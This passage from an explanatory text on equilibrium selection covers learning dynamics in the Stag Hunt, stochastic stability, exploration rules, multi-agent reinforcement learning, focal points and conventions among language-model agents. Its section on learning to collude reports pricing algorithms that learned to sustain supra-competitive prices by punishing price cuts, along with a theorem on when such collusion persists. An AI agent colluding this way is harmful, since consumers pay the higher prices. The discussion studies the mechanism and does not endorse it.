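The importance of history in Weber's experiment suggests that, instead of assuming a selection principle, a modeller could simulate how agents learn from experience and see which equilibrium they reach. The modeller still has to specify where the agents start, how they adjust and how often they explore or make mistakes, and all of these can change the result.

### Starting points

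Suppose a large population of hunters meets in random pairs to play the Stag Hunt, and from time to time some of them switch to whichever action is doing better. If more than 3/4 hunt stag, hunting stag has the higher average payoff, so others switch to it until everyone hunts stag. If fewer than 3/4 do, everyone ends up hunting hare. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the basin of the stag equilibrium is the top quarter of the possible starting shares of stag hunters.

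The basins also depend on how the agents adjust. Let two learning agents, Ann and Bob, hunt stag with probabilities *p* and *q*. Ann averages 4*pq* + 3(1 − *p*), which changes at a rate of 4*q* − 3 as *p* rises. Under plain gradient ascent, each agent moves its probability in the direction that raises its own payoff, at a speed given by this rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4q - 3, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 4p - 3.$$

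Adding the two equations shows that *p* + *q* grows if it starts above 3/2 and shrinks if it starts below. If a modeller draws both starting probabilities uniformly at random, the agents reach stag one time in eight.

The replicator dynamic, a standard rule in evolutionary game theory, multiplies the first rate by *p*(1 − *p*) and the second by *q*(1 − *q*), so probabilities near 0 or 1 change slowly. Under this rule, stag's basin covers about 16 percent of the starting points. If Ann starts at 0.95 and Bob at 0.5, the replicator dynamic leads to stag, because Ann's probability hardly changes while Bob's rises towards it. Plain gradient ascent leads to hare from the same start. Both rules move each agent towards a higher payoff, and a modeller could easily pick either one for convenience.

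### Rare mistakes

Starting points matter less in the long run if agents sometimes make mistakes, because the population can then leave any equilibrium. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) use this idea to select an equilibrium.

Take 20 hunters who pair off at random each day. Each hunter chooses the best reply to what the other 19 did the day before, which is stag if at least 15 of them hunted stag. With a small probability *ε*, a hunter does the opposite by mistake. The argument then runs as follows:

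1. Without mistakes, the population settles at all stag or all hare and stays there.
2. With mistakes, the population can get from any state to any other. The share of days it spends in each state over the long run therefore doesn't depend on where it started.
3. If *ε* is small, the population spends almost all its days at or near all stag or all hare. To leave all hare, 16 hunters have to make a mistake on the same day. To leave all stag, 5 are enough.
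4. The daily chance of leaving hare is therefore roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{16}$, and that of leaving stag to $\varepsilon^{5}$. The ratio of days at stag to days at hare is proportional to $\varepsilon^{11}$, which vanishes as mistakes become rarer.

Five mistakes are enough to leave stag because each of the 15 remaining stag hunters then sees only 14 others hunting stag and switches to hare. The five who made the mistake see 15 others and go back to stag, but the next day they are the only ones hunting it, and everyone turns to hare. If the hunters adjust one at a time, 15 mistakes can be enough to leave hare, in line with the threshold of 3/4.

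A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not fall to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In this population, all hare is the only stochastically stable state, because it has the larger basin and so takes more mistakes to escape than all stag. In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the larger basin is the risk-dominant one.

Young's players know even less than these hunters. Different people play each time, and each responds to incomplete information about what others did in the past, so they need no common knowledge and only a little rationality. His method also covers games with more than two equilibria. He draws an arrow from each equilibrium to each of the others and labels it with the number of mistakes the move requires. For each equilibrium, he then finds the set of arrows with the fewest total mistakes that includes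 a path to it from every other equilibrium. The equilibrium with the lowest total is stochastically stable. In the hunters' case, hare's total is 5 and stag's is 16.

This long run can take so long to arrive that, for most practical purposes, starting points still matter. If the hunters make mistakes one time in a hundred, a population at all stag, the equilibrium that the theory rules out, takes about 2,000 years on average to leave, and a population at all hare takes about $6 \times 10^{25}$ years. With mistakes one time in ten, stag lasts only 23 days on average and hare about 8 billion years. Larger populations take even longer to leave, since the number of simultaneous mistakes required grows in proportion to their size.

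### Mistakes that depend on the situation

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are equally likely at both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, dropped this assumption. In their example, both players get 8 if they match on the first action and 6 if they match on the second. In a mismatch, the player on the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. With equal mistake rates, the population spends almost all its time at the second equilibrium. Bergin and Lipman then set the mistake rate to $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ in the states that lead to the first equilibrium and left it at $\varepsilon$ elsewhere. In a large population, any $\alpha$ above 3/2 selects the first equilibrium instead.

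For the 20 hunters, the corresponding threshold is 16/5 = 3.2. For example, if mistakes near all stag have probability $\varepsilon^{4}$, the chance of leaving stag is proportional to $\varepsilon^{20}$ and the chance of leaving hare to $\varepsilon^{16}$, so stag is now stochastically stable. The mistake rates have to fall at different speeds, because making mistakes near stag rarer by only a constant factor stops mattering as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

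Bergin and Lipman prove that this works in general. For any long-run prediction consistent with the mistake-free process, some choice of small mistake rates brings the process with mistakes as close to that prediction as one likes. The selection therefore comes entirely from the restriction on mistake rates, and a theorist has to justify that restriction by explaining what the mistakes are. If the mistakes are experiments, hunters who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment.

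In reply, *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2002) lets players choose how careful to be by weighing the cost of control against the payoff they would lose by making a mistake. Mistakes are then rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which supports the original result that this equilibrium is selected. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this finding comes from the players' attention to losses rather than from control costs.

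The two views give different results in the Stag Hunt. A hunter who deviates alone by mistake loses 1 when everyone else hunts stag and 3 when everyone else hunts hare, so hunters who think about losses are more careful when everyone hunts hare. Hunters who experiment when dissatisfied with their payoff experiment less when everyone hunts stag, because they get 4 instead of 3. Which description fits people is an empirical question, but for AI agents, the designer writes the exploration rule.

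### Exploration rules that select high payoffs

In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) designed a learning rule in which dissatisfied agents explore more. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) extended this rule to games that move through a series of states and to agents that observe one another imperfectly.

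Learning proceeds in long epochs. Throughout an epoch, an agent holds a belief about the others' policies and plays a slightly randomized best response to it. At the end, it may run a statistical test of the belief against what it observed. If the data reject the belief, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability

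$$\xi^{\,f_i(V_i)}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the payoff the agent expects under its belief, $f_i$ is an increasing function that the designer chooses, and *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1. The agent explores less often when it expects a higher payoff.

Wang and Wu prove that as *ξ* goes to zero, the agents spend almost all their time in states where their beliefs are accurate to within the test's tolerance. These states are approximate Nash equilibria. Among them, the process selects those with the largest value of

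$$\min_i f_i(V_i).$$

The least satisfied agent is most likely to disturb an equilibrium, so the equilibria that last are those where the least satisfied agent does best.

Suppose $f_i(x) = x$ for both players of the Stag Hunt and *ξ* = 0.1. Each agent explores about once in 10,000 tests at the stag equilibrium and about once in 1,000 at the hare equilibrium. A single exploration can be enough to leave either equilibrium, because the agent may draw a belief whose best response makes everyone's beliefs fail the next test. All the agents then draw again and can end up with any beliefs. The size of the basins therefore no longer matters, and the process selects stag, where agents explore less often.

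The tests must be very reliable, or false rejections would disturb the good equilibrium too often. In Yang and Wu's version, with these payoffs and *ξ* = 0.1, the permitted error rate is below one in a hundred million, so each epoch needs a great many rounds.

Different functions $f_i$ favour different agents. In the earlier example, Ann prefers a film and Bob a board game. Suppose each gets 2 from going together to their own favourite, 1 from going together to the other's and 0 from going alone. If both have the same function, the film and the board game tie, because the less satisfied player gets 1 either way. If Ann's designer halves her transformed values, she becomes harder to satisfy. The minimum is then 1 at the film and 0.5 at the board game, so the process selects the film. If Bob's designer does the same, the tie returns. When the agents' interests conflict, the designers would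 therefore have to agree on the exploration rules.

### Learning to collude

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learning pricing programs in simulated markets learned to charge more than the competitive price. The programs sustained the high prices without communicating, by punishing price cuts. Wang and Wu cite later simulations of how monitoring and algorithm design affect prices, and theoretical work on which payoffs agents with limited memory can learn to obtain. Their own result concerns why collusion would persist when competition is also an equilibrium.

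They study repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, each earns 16, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. If each produces 3, each earns 18, but either can earn 20 by raising its output to 4 while the other stays at 3. In a repeated market, the firms can sustain the lower output by both producing 4 for a few rounds after either one cheats. Cheating earns a firm an extra 2 once, and each round of punishment costs it 2, so two rounds deter a sufficiently patient firm.

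Producing 4 in every round remains an equilibrium, but firms that explore more when they earn less will leave it more readily than they leave the collusive equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove that some choice of learning parameters makes every stochastically stable outcome collusive if the firms have long enough memory, are patient enough and observe output accurately enough. In a collusive outcome, even the lowest-earning firm earns more than the lowest competitive profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of the best outcome in which all produce the same amount. Lengthening the firms' memory never reduces their own estimate of the selected minimum profit.

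None of the firms is programmed to maximize joint profit. The same rule that leads to a good outcome in the Stag Hunt produces collusion here, because it depends only on the players' payoffs, and the consumers who pay the higher price are not players.

Wang and Wu describe collusion as inevitable under their conditions, which are demanding. The agents need a model of the game, and they must keep to common epochs and restart the market together to collect data. The number of histories they must learn about also grows quickly with the length of their memory. With two firms, seven possible outputs each and no noise, there are 2,401 possible histories of two rounds and about 282 million of five. The theorem gives a reason why learning could favour collusion, but it doesn't show that today's pricing software meets its conditions.

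### Learners that anticipate one another

Many current systems learn by policy gradients, adjusting the parameters of a policy in a direction that raises its average payoff. The two equations for Ann and Bob are a very simple case. Angeliki Giannou and colleagues proved in 2022 that such methods converge to a stable Nash equilibrium if they start close enough to it. Their result does not establish which equilibrium the methods reach from other starting points.

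*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often learning enters the basin of a chosen target equilibrium. It tests Meta-MAPG, an existing method that corrects each agent's gradient in two ways. The own-learning correction accounts for how the agent's current policy affects its own later learning, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects what the other agents learn.

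A one-step version of the peer-learning correction is easy to work out for the Stag Hunt. Suppose Bob's next step will change *q* by *η*(4*p* − 3), where *η* is his step size. If Ann raises *p* slightly, Bob's next *q* rises by 4*η* times as much, and each unit of *q* adds 4*p* to her expected payoff. The correction therefore adds 16*ηp* to her gradient of 4*q* − 3. This always pushes her towards stag, because hunting it more often teaches Bob to do the same. If *η* is 0.05, two agents who use the correction and start at the same probability reach stag from any starting point above 0.625, compared with 0.75 without the correction.

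Shcherbinin and colleagues started agents from 441 points on a grid of Stag Hunt policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0 percent of them and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 percent. The points that Meta-MAPG gained lay along the boundary between the two basins, and it lost none. To find out which correction was responsible, the researchers then ran each version from 100 random starts in the Stag Hunt and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

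| Method | Stag Hunt, ended in cooperation | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ended in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning correction accounts for the whole gain in the Stag Hunt and most of it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary policy gradient with its steps scaled up to match still reached only 27.2 percent, so larger steps do not explain the gain. Raising the strength of the correction from zero to the highest setting tested increased the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 29.8 to 62.8 percent. A researcher who sets this strength therefore also sets how often the agents cooperate.

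A permanent correction can make learning stop at a point other than the original game's equilibrium. Switching the correction off once the agents are in the right basin of attraction avoids this. In an 80-run test on the Stag Hunt, cooperation was 42.5 percent when the correction was switched off partway and 41.25 percent when it stayed on, so the shift made little practical difference.

The method is still unproven with neural networks. In a version of Overcooked where two cooks must work together to make soup, the median score was zero for every method. The peer-learning version had the highest average, but nearly all of it came from one of its 25 runs. In a neural version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every method tested ended in mutual defection. Shcherbinin and colleagues also note that their theory takes the target equilibrium as given. Selecting by payoff dominance, total welfare or fairness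 may lead to different targets, and a learning method can't determine which to aim for.

### Building a selection rule into the algorithm

Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, handle equilibrium selection in a separate part of the algorithm. Their framework covers stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. A critic estimates the value of each joint action in each state. An actor treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies a learning rule whose selection properties are already known. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the whole algorithm inherits these properties.

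One such rule is log-linear learning. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action and picks each option with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{-u}$, where *u* is the option's payoff if the other agents don't change their actions. When *ε* is small, the agent nearly always picks the best option. The rule selects well in potential games, where a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes action. In these games, the long-run probability of each outcome is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-\phi}$, where *φ* is the outcome's potential. In the Stag Hunt, the potential is 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 when they differ. With *ε* = 0.1, both hunt hare 98.8 percent of the time and both hunt stag 1 percent of the time.

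Another rule marks each agent as content or discontent. Content agents nearly always repeat their last action, and discontent ones choose at random. After a change, an agent is more likely to become content if its payoff is high. The rule selects the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if that outcome is not an equilibrium. A third rule selects the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

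The second and third rules assume that no player's payoff is immune to what the others do, which fails when a hare is always worth 3. So take the version of the Stag Hunt from Aumann's argument, in which a hare hunter gets 3.5 if the other hunts stag. With the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma beside it, the three rules select:

| Learning rule | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | Both hunt hare | Both defect |
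| Content and discontent agents | Both hunt stag | Both cooperate |
| Best pure equilibrium | Both hunt stag | Both defect |

The choice of learning rule also determines whether Ann goes to the forest or stays at home for a payoff of 3.5, as the choice of solver does in Nash-Q. She stays at home under log-linear learning, which makes the forest worth about 3, and goes under either of the other rules, which make it worth about 4. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a designer can switch rules and know in advance how the selection will change.

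### What learning does not guarantee

The learning rules discussed so far were designed, or at least chosen, for the outcomes they lead to. Much of learning theory uses a weaker requirement, called no regret. A player's regret is how much more they could have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did. A learning method has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever the others do.

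If all players learn in this way, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, the looser relatives of correlated equilibria in which no player gains by always playing one fixed action instead. In symbols, a distribution *μ* over joint actions belongs to this set if

$$\sum_{a} \mu(a)\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

for every player *i* and every fixed action $a_i'$.

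In the Stag Hunt, this guarantee allows many patterns of play. Suppose Ann and Bob both hunt stag in 60 percent of rounds and both hunt hare in 10 percent. Only Ann hunts stag in another 15 percent, and only Bob does in the remaining 15 percent. Each gets an average payoff of 3.15. Always hunting hare would give 3, and so would always hunting stag, because the other hunter hunts stag in 75 percent of rounds. Neither has any regret, even though they choose different actions in 30 percent of rounds. They would also have no regret if they always hunted stag together or always hunted hare together, so the guarantee doesn't determine which pattern to expect.

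Learning also doesn't always lead to a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, if Ann and Bob both follow plain gradient ascent, their probabilities of playing heads circle the equilibrium at 1/2 without getting closer. In 2023 Jason Milionis and colleagues proved that in some games, no deterministic rule that maps the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones converges to Nash equilibria from every starting point. Yang and Wu's theorem doesn't contradict this, because their agents explore at random and stay close to an equilibrium most of the time rather than converging to it.

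D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask what standard learning algorithms reach in games with several states. These algorithms are unlikely to find a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the distribution of joint actions depends only on the current state, because even approximating one is computationally hard in general. D'Andrea and Light propose a weaker notion, the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium.

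In this equilibrium, a mediator draws a set of policies, one per player, and a state that these policies would lead to. The players see the state but not the policies. A player may follow the policy drawn for them or replace their current action with a fixed one, after which everyone follows the drawn policies. The mediator's distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains from such a replacement in any state that occurs. With a single state, this is the ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium.

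In their example, two players can each invest to make a good state more likely. In the bad state, a player wants to invest only if the other invests less than half the time. If the players use fixed, independent policies, there are three equilibria: one invests and the other doesn't, the reverse, or each invests with probability 1/2. The new notion also allows many other combinations. For example, the mediator may pick one player at random to invest with probability 2/3 while the other doesn't, so that each invests a third of the time overall.

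D'Andrea and Light prove that two standard kinds of algorithm, an actor-critic method and a policy-gradient method, approach the set of these equilibria in every finite game of this type, given mild conditions. For the policy-gradient method, the bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of episodes, so training for a thousand times as many episodes reduces the bound tenfold.

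They also prove a converse, that for every equilibrium in the set, some algorithm that has no regret in each state and evaluates the current policies accurately will converge to it. These two properties therefore can't narrow the set further. To predict which equilibrium a particular group of agents will reach, a modeller has to use the details of the algorithm and its starting point.

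## Focal points and conventions

Agents can learn their way to an equilibrium only if they meet often enough. People who meet once and can't talk beforehand often coordinate anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that they do it by looking for a focal point, a choice that stands out and that each can expect the other to notice.

### The New York meeting question

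Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they had arranged no place or time and could not get in touch. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station is no better as a meeting place than a library or a bar, but many people thought of it and expected others to think of it too. Trains from New Haven to New York arrive at Grand Central, and Schelling noted that this might have affected the result.

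In another of Schelling's questions, two people each write down a claim to part of $100. Each gets the amount they claimed if the claims add up to $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, yet 36 of 40 people claimed $50.

With only two possible meeting places, the first problem has this payoff table:

| | Grand Central | Library |
|---|---|---|
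| **Grand Central** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Library** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Swapping the two names would leave every payoff unchanged, so the payoffs can't explain why people go to the station. The explanation lies in the names, which game theorists call labels and usually treat as a convenience for the reader.

Harsanyi and Selten turned this habit into a requirement. In their theory, renaming or reordering the actions must not change which equilibrium is selected. Since the two meeting places differ only in name, the theory must treat them alike. That leaves the mixed equilibrium, where the two people miss each other half the time. With ten equally good places, they would meet one time in ten. Other-play applies the same restriction to agents that share no labels. The requirement makes sense for a theory meant to follow from payoffs and rationality alone, but it rules out focal points by design.

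### Picking freely and picking to match

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994) tested Schelling's idea with money at stake. They asked 88 people to answer a list of open questions in any way they liked. Another 90 people answered the same questions but were paid for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. The most common answers included:

| Question | Picking freely | Trying to match |
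|---|---|---|
| Any day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| Any number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
| Any colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| Heads or tails | Heads, 76% | Heads, 87% |

People trying to match agreed far more often than those picking freely, and in two of these four cases they agreed on something other than the free pickers' favourite. So they were doing more than reporting their own preferences and hoping others shared them.

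Labels lose much of their power to coordinate players when the players disagree even slightly about which outcome is best. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs of people in Chicago to name either the Sears Tower or the much less famous AT&T Building. When a match on either building paid both people $100, 90 percent named the Sears Tower, which gives two random people an 82 percent chance of matching. In another version, a match on one building paid the first person $101 and the second $100, and a match on the other paid the reverse. The share naming the Sears Tower fell to about 60 percent, and the chance of a match fell to 52 percent.

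They found a stranger pattern with the plain labels X and Y. Each row below gives the payoffs for matching, with the first player's listed first:

| Both choose X | Both choose Y | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

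With a difference of ten cents, most players chose the option better for the other person. With a difference of a dollar or more, most chose the option better for themselves. Either way, they did worse than if they had tossed coins.

This limits how much focal points can contribute to theories of equilibrium selection, since exact ties in everyone's payoffs are rare outside the laboratory. But cues can still help players coordinate when their interests conflict. In the Bargaining Table game, two players sit at different squares of a board and separately assign each of several discs to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose points. With *k* discs there are $2^k$ equilibria, one for each way of dividing them. A natural rule is to give each disc to whoever sits closer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* recomputed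 results from an earlier study of university students. Pairs of students earned a combined 51.5 points over the games. When one side followed the distance rule instead, the total rose to 65.6 or 75.7, depending on which side it was. If both sides claimed every disc, they would lose a combined 41.6 points. Many students thus followed the distance cue despite the conflict, though they would have earned more by following it consistently.

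### Why prominence should matter to a rational player

As in the Stag Hunt, Ann should go wherever she expects Bob to go, and Bob wherever he expects Ann to go. The station's fame alone gives neither of them a reason to expect anything in particular. Theorists have tried to resolve this circularity in several ways.

Level-k theory starts from a level-0 player, who chooses on impulse without thinking about the other player and tends to pick whatever comes to mind first. A level-1 player predicts that choice and matches it, a level-2 player matches the level-1 player, and so on. In a pure matching game, even a slight level-0 tendency towards one option leads all the higher levels to choose it. In a closely related theory, cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of the levels below.

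The theory also accounts for the reversal in the X and Y games. Suppose that level-0 players choose their own better-paying option 53 percent of the time. A level-1 first player then expects the second player to choose X, which pays the second player more, with probability 0.53. When the difference in payoffs is ten cents, X is worth 0.53 × 5 = $2.65 to her on average and Y is worth 0.47 × 5.10 = $2.40, so she picks X. When the difference is a dollar, Y is worth 0.47 × 6 = $2.82, so she picks Y, which pays her more. The second player reasons in the same way, so they fail to coordinate in both games.

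Michael Bacharach looked instead at how players describe their options to themselves, a description he called a frame. Suppose two people each have to choose one of four squares, three of them blue and one red, and win a prize if they choose the same one. Someone who sees only four squares can do no better than pick at random, and two such people match a quarter of the time. If both also see the colours, each has two further options, "pick the red one" and "pick a blue one". They always match if both pick the red one, and match a third of the time if both pick a blue one. The red square is then the payoff-dominant choice among the options as they describe them.

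Frames matter most when the players may not notice the same things. Suppose two players try to choose the same block from a set of wooden blocks. Two blocks are red, which everybody notices, and one has an unusual grain, which each player notices with probability *v*. If players who notice the grain choose that block, each of them matches with probability *v*. If they choose a red block like everyone else, they match half the time. The grain is therefore the better cue only if *v* is above one half. Bacharach's theory predicts that people become less likely to choose an odd object as it becomes harder to notice, even when they have noticed it themselves.

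Bacharach and Sugden also developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?". She looks for the rule that would work best if both followed it, then plays her part. This avoids the circularity because she no longer needs a prior expectation about the other player, but it gives up the usual assumption that players respond to what they expect others to do.

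Level-k theory and team reasoning predict different choices in the Stag Hunt. If level-0 hunters choose stag or hare with equal probability, hunters at level 1 and above choose hare, whereas two team reasoners choose stag. In matching games, level-k players should choose whatever they believe people pick on impulse, while team reasoners may choose an option that hardly anyone would pick on impulse if it is the only one of its kind.

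Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) used this difference in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with about 50 people in each. Participants answered multiple-choice questions under one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what another person picked, or coordinate with another person. According to level-k theory, people who coordinate should behave like people who guess. The researchers measured agreement with a normalized coordination index,

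$$\mathrm{NCI} = m \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where *m* is the number of options, *n* the number of people and $m_j$ the number who chose option *j*. The sum is the probability that two people drawn at random chose the same option. Random choice gives an index of about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options gives 5.

In Amsterdam the average was 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. In Nottingham it was 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. The jump from guessing to coordinating in Amsterdam favours team reasoning, while the small gap in Nottingham favours cognitive hierarchy. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people reason differently in different contexts. One of the Nottingham questions offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. A team reasoner who noticed that only Ontario is in Canada could have chosen it, but most people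 who guessed or coordinated chose Florida.

### Conventions among language-model agents

A focal point depends on some shared background, but a population without one can build a convention through repeated meetings. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which randomly paired players each propose a name for something and are rewarded if the names match. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, recalls a 2015 experiment in which he and Damon Centola had people play the game by naming a face. One name spread to the whole group when anyone could meet anyone, but different local names could persist when people met only certain neighbours.

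Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with language models. In the standard version, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters of the alphabet, shown in a new random order each time. Each agent gained points for a match, lost points for a mismatch, and remembered its last five rounds. The prompt didn't mention that the agents belonged to a population, yet in every population all the agents eventually gave the same letter. Three of the four models reached this consensus by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing from up to 26 letters.

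Over repeated runs, some of the ten letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. This was partly because individual agents preferred certain letters. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most chose A from the start and the group always settled on it. But Ashery and colleagues also found favourites where individual agents showed no measurable bias in their first choice. When the only options were Q and M, for example, such agents still usually converged on the same one.

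To see how this could happen, suppose half the agents start with Q and half with M. After a mismatch, an agent that said Q repeats it 70 percent of the time, while one that said M repeats it 50 percent of the time. Half of the first pairs mismatch, and their members next say Q with an average probability of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. If agents that matched repeat their choice, Q's share rises to 55 percent after one round, so more agents encounter Q in the next. The bias lies in how the agents react to experience, so a test of their first choices wouldn't reveal it. As with the learning rules in the previous section, the details of how agents adjust determine which equilibrium they reach.

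Chance matters less in large populations. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can amplify individual biases, create new ones or override them, and that above a critical size the outcome becomes deterministic. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes follow-up work that replaced the language models with simulated agents, which chose words with probabilities measured once from each model. The critical size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. Above it, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. In some cases the other word was also a stable equilibrium, but populations starting from the same conditions never reached it. A researcher who saw the same result in a hundred runs of such a large simulation might conclude that the game had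 only one equilibrium, when the runs had all started in the same basin of attraction.

Agents can also fall into line without any reward for agreeing. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports on a study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in *Science Advances*, which used ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, an agent saw the current choices of all the others and chose again, with no memory, no payoff and no instruction to follow the majority. In the preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), the researchers summarize each model's behaviour by a "majority force", *β*. If *m* is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, the next agent chooses the first with probability

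$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\big].$$

In a group split 60 to 40, *m* = 0.2. If *β* is 1.5, the next agent joins the majority with probability 0.65, so the majority tends to grow. If *β* is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the majority tends to shrink. The change from shrinking to growing occurs at *β* = 1.

The majority force depended on the model and group size, and above a certain size consensus became extremely unlikely. Öz gives limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and perhaps 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are now old. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports similar measurements on Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini, in which the majority force stayed level or rose slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500. The limit may therefore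 be much higher for newer models, or absent in practice.

However, these agents had a great deal of help because they saw everyone else's current choice. Two agents in separate rooms choosing between Grand Central and the library would not have that information. The experiment also gives little indication of which option will win. Without a bias, an early majority that arose by chance can determine the outcome, so two groups can settle on different options.

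Agents outside such controlled games show the same dependence on local history. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli et al., 2026) tracked newly coined names through more than 2.5 million messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Agents were more likely to adopt names they had encountered, and adoption was highest close to the agent that coined the name. In the towns and on the network, shorter names did better. In follow-up experiments, agents had to label objects with no distinguishing features, so nothing about the objects could make one label more natural than another. Agents still introduced labels, and independent populations settled on different ones.

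*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 17 conventions on a public wiki, each with two competing forms. In 348 cases, an account used a convention for the first time when one form was more common on the page and the other was more common among the latest thirty uses. The account followed the page 72 percent of the time. As a result, each page was consistent within itself, but conventions differed from page to page.

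Identical agents can also diverge. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) split eight clones into two groups of four that could talk only among themselves. The overlap in wording within groups exceeded the overlap between groups by 0.059 after five rounds and by 0.087 after thirty. No such gap appeared in a network where all eight could talk. The differences are small and partly reflect the vocabulary of separate conversations, but they arose between copies of one model with the same training.

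### One model family, several families, and people

Direct tests of focal points remove the conversation and ask models to match at the first attempt. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models, with the options in varying order. The averages for people and for two families of models were:

| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
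|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family matched each other about as well as people did, or better. But people improved a great deal when asked to coordinate, and the models hardly improved. Most of the models' agreement was already there when they were told that only their own choice counted. They matched because they were similar, and they showed little sign of looking for an option the other would also choose. On a question about prizes, the models in the main analysis agreed slightly more when choosing only for themselves (2.8) than when coordinating (2.71).

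More reasoning didn't improve coordination. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on its list, which is useless when the other player's list is in a different order.

Agreement was lower when models from different families were mixed, and in Nottingham these mixed groups did clearly worse than people at guessing and coordinating. Mixing people with GPT-oss-120B was worse still, lowering the coordination index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham compared with people alone.

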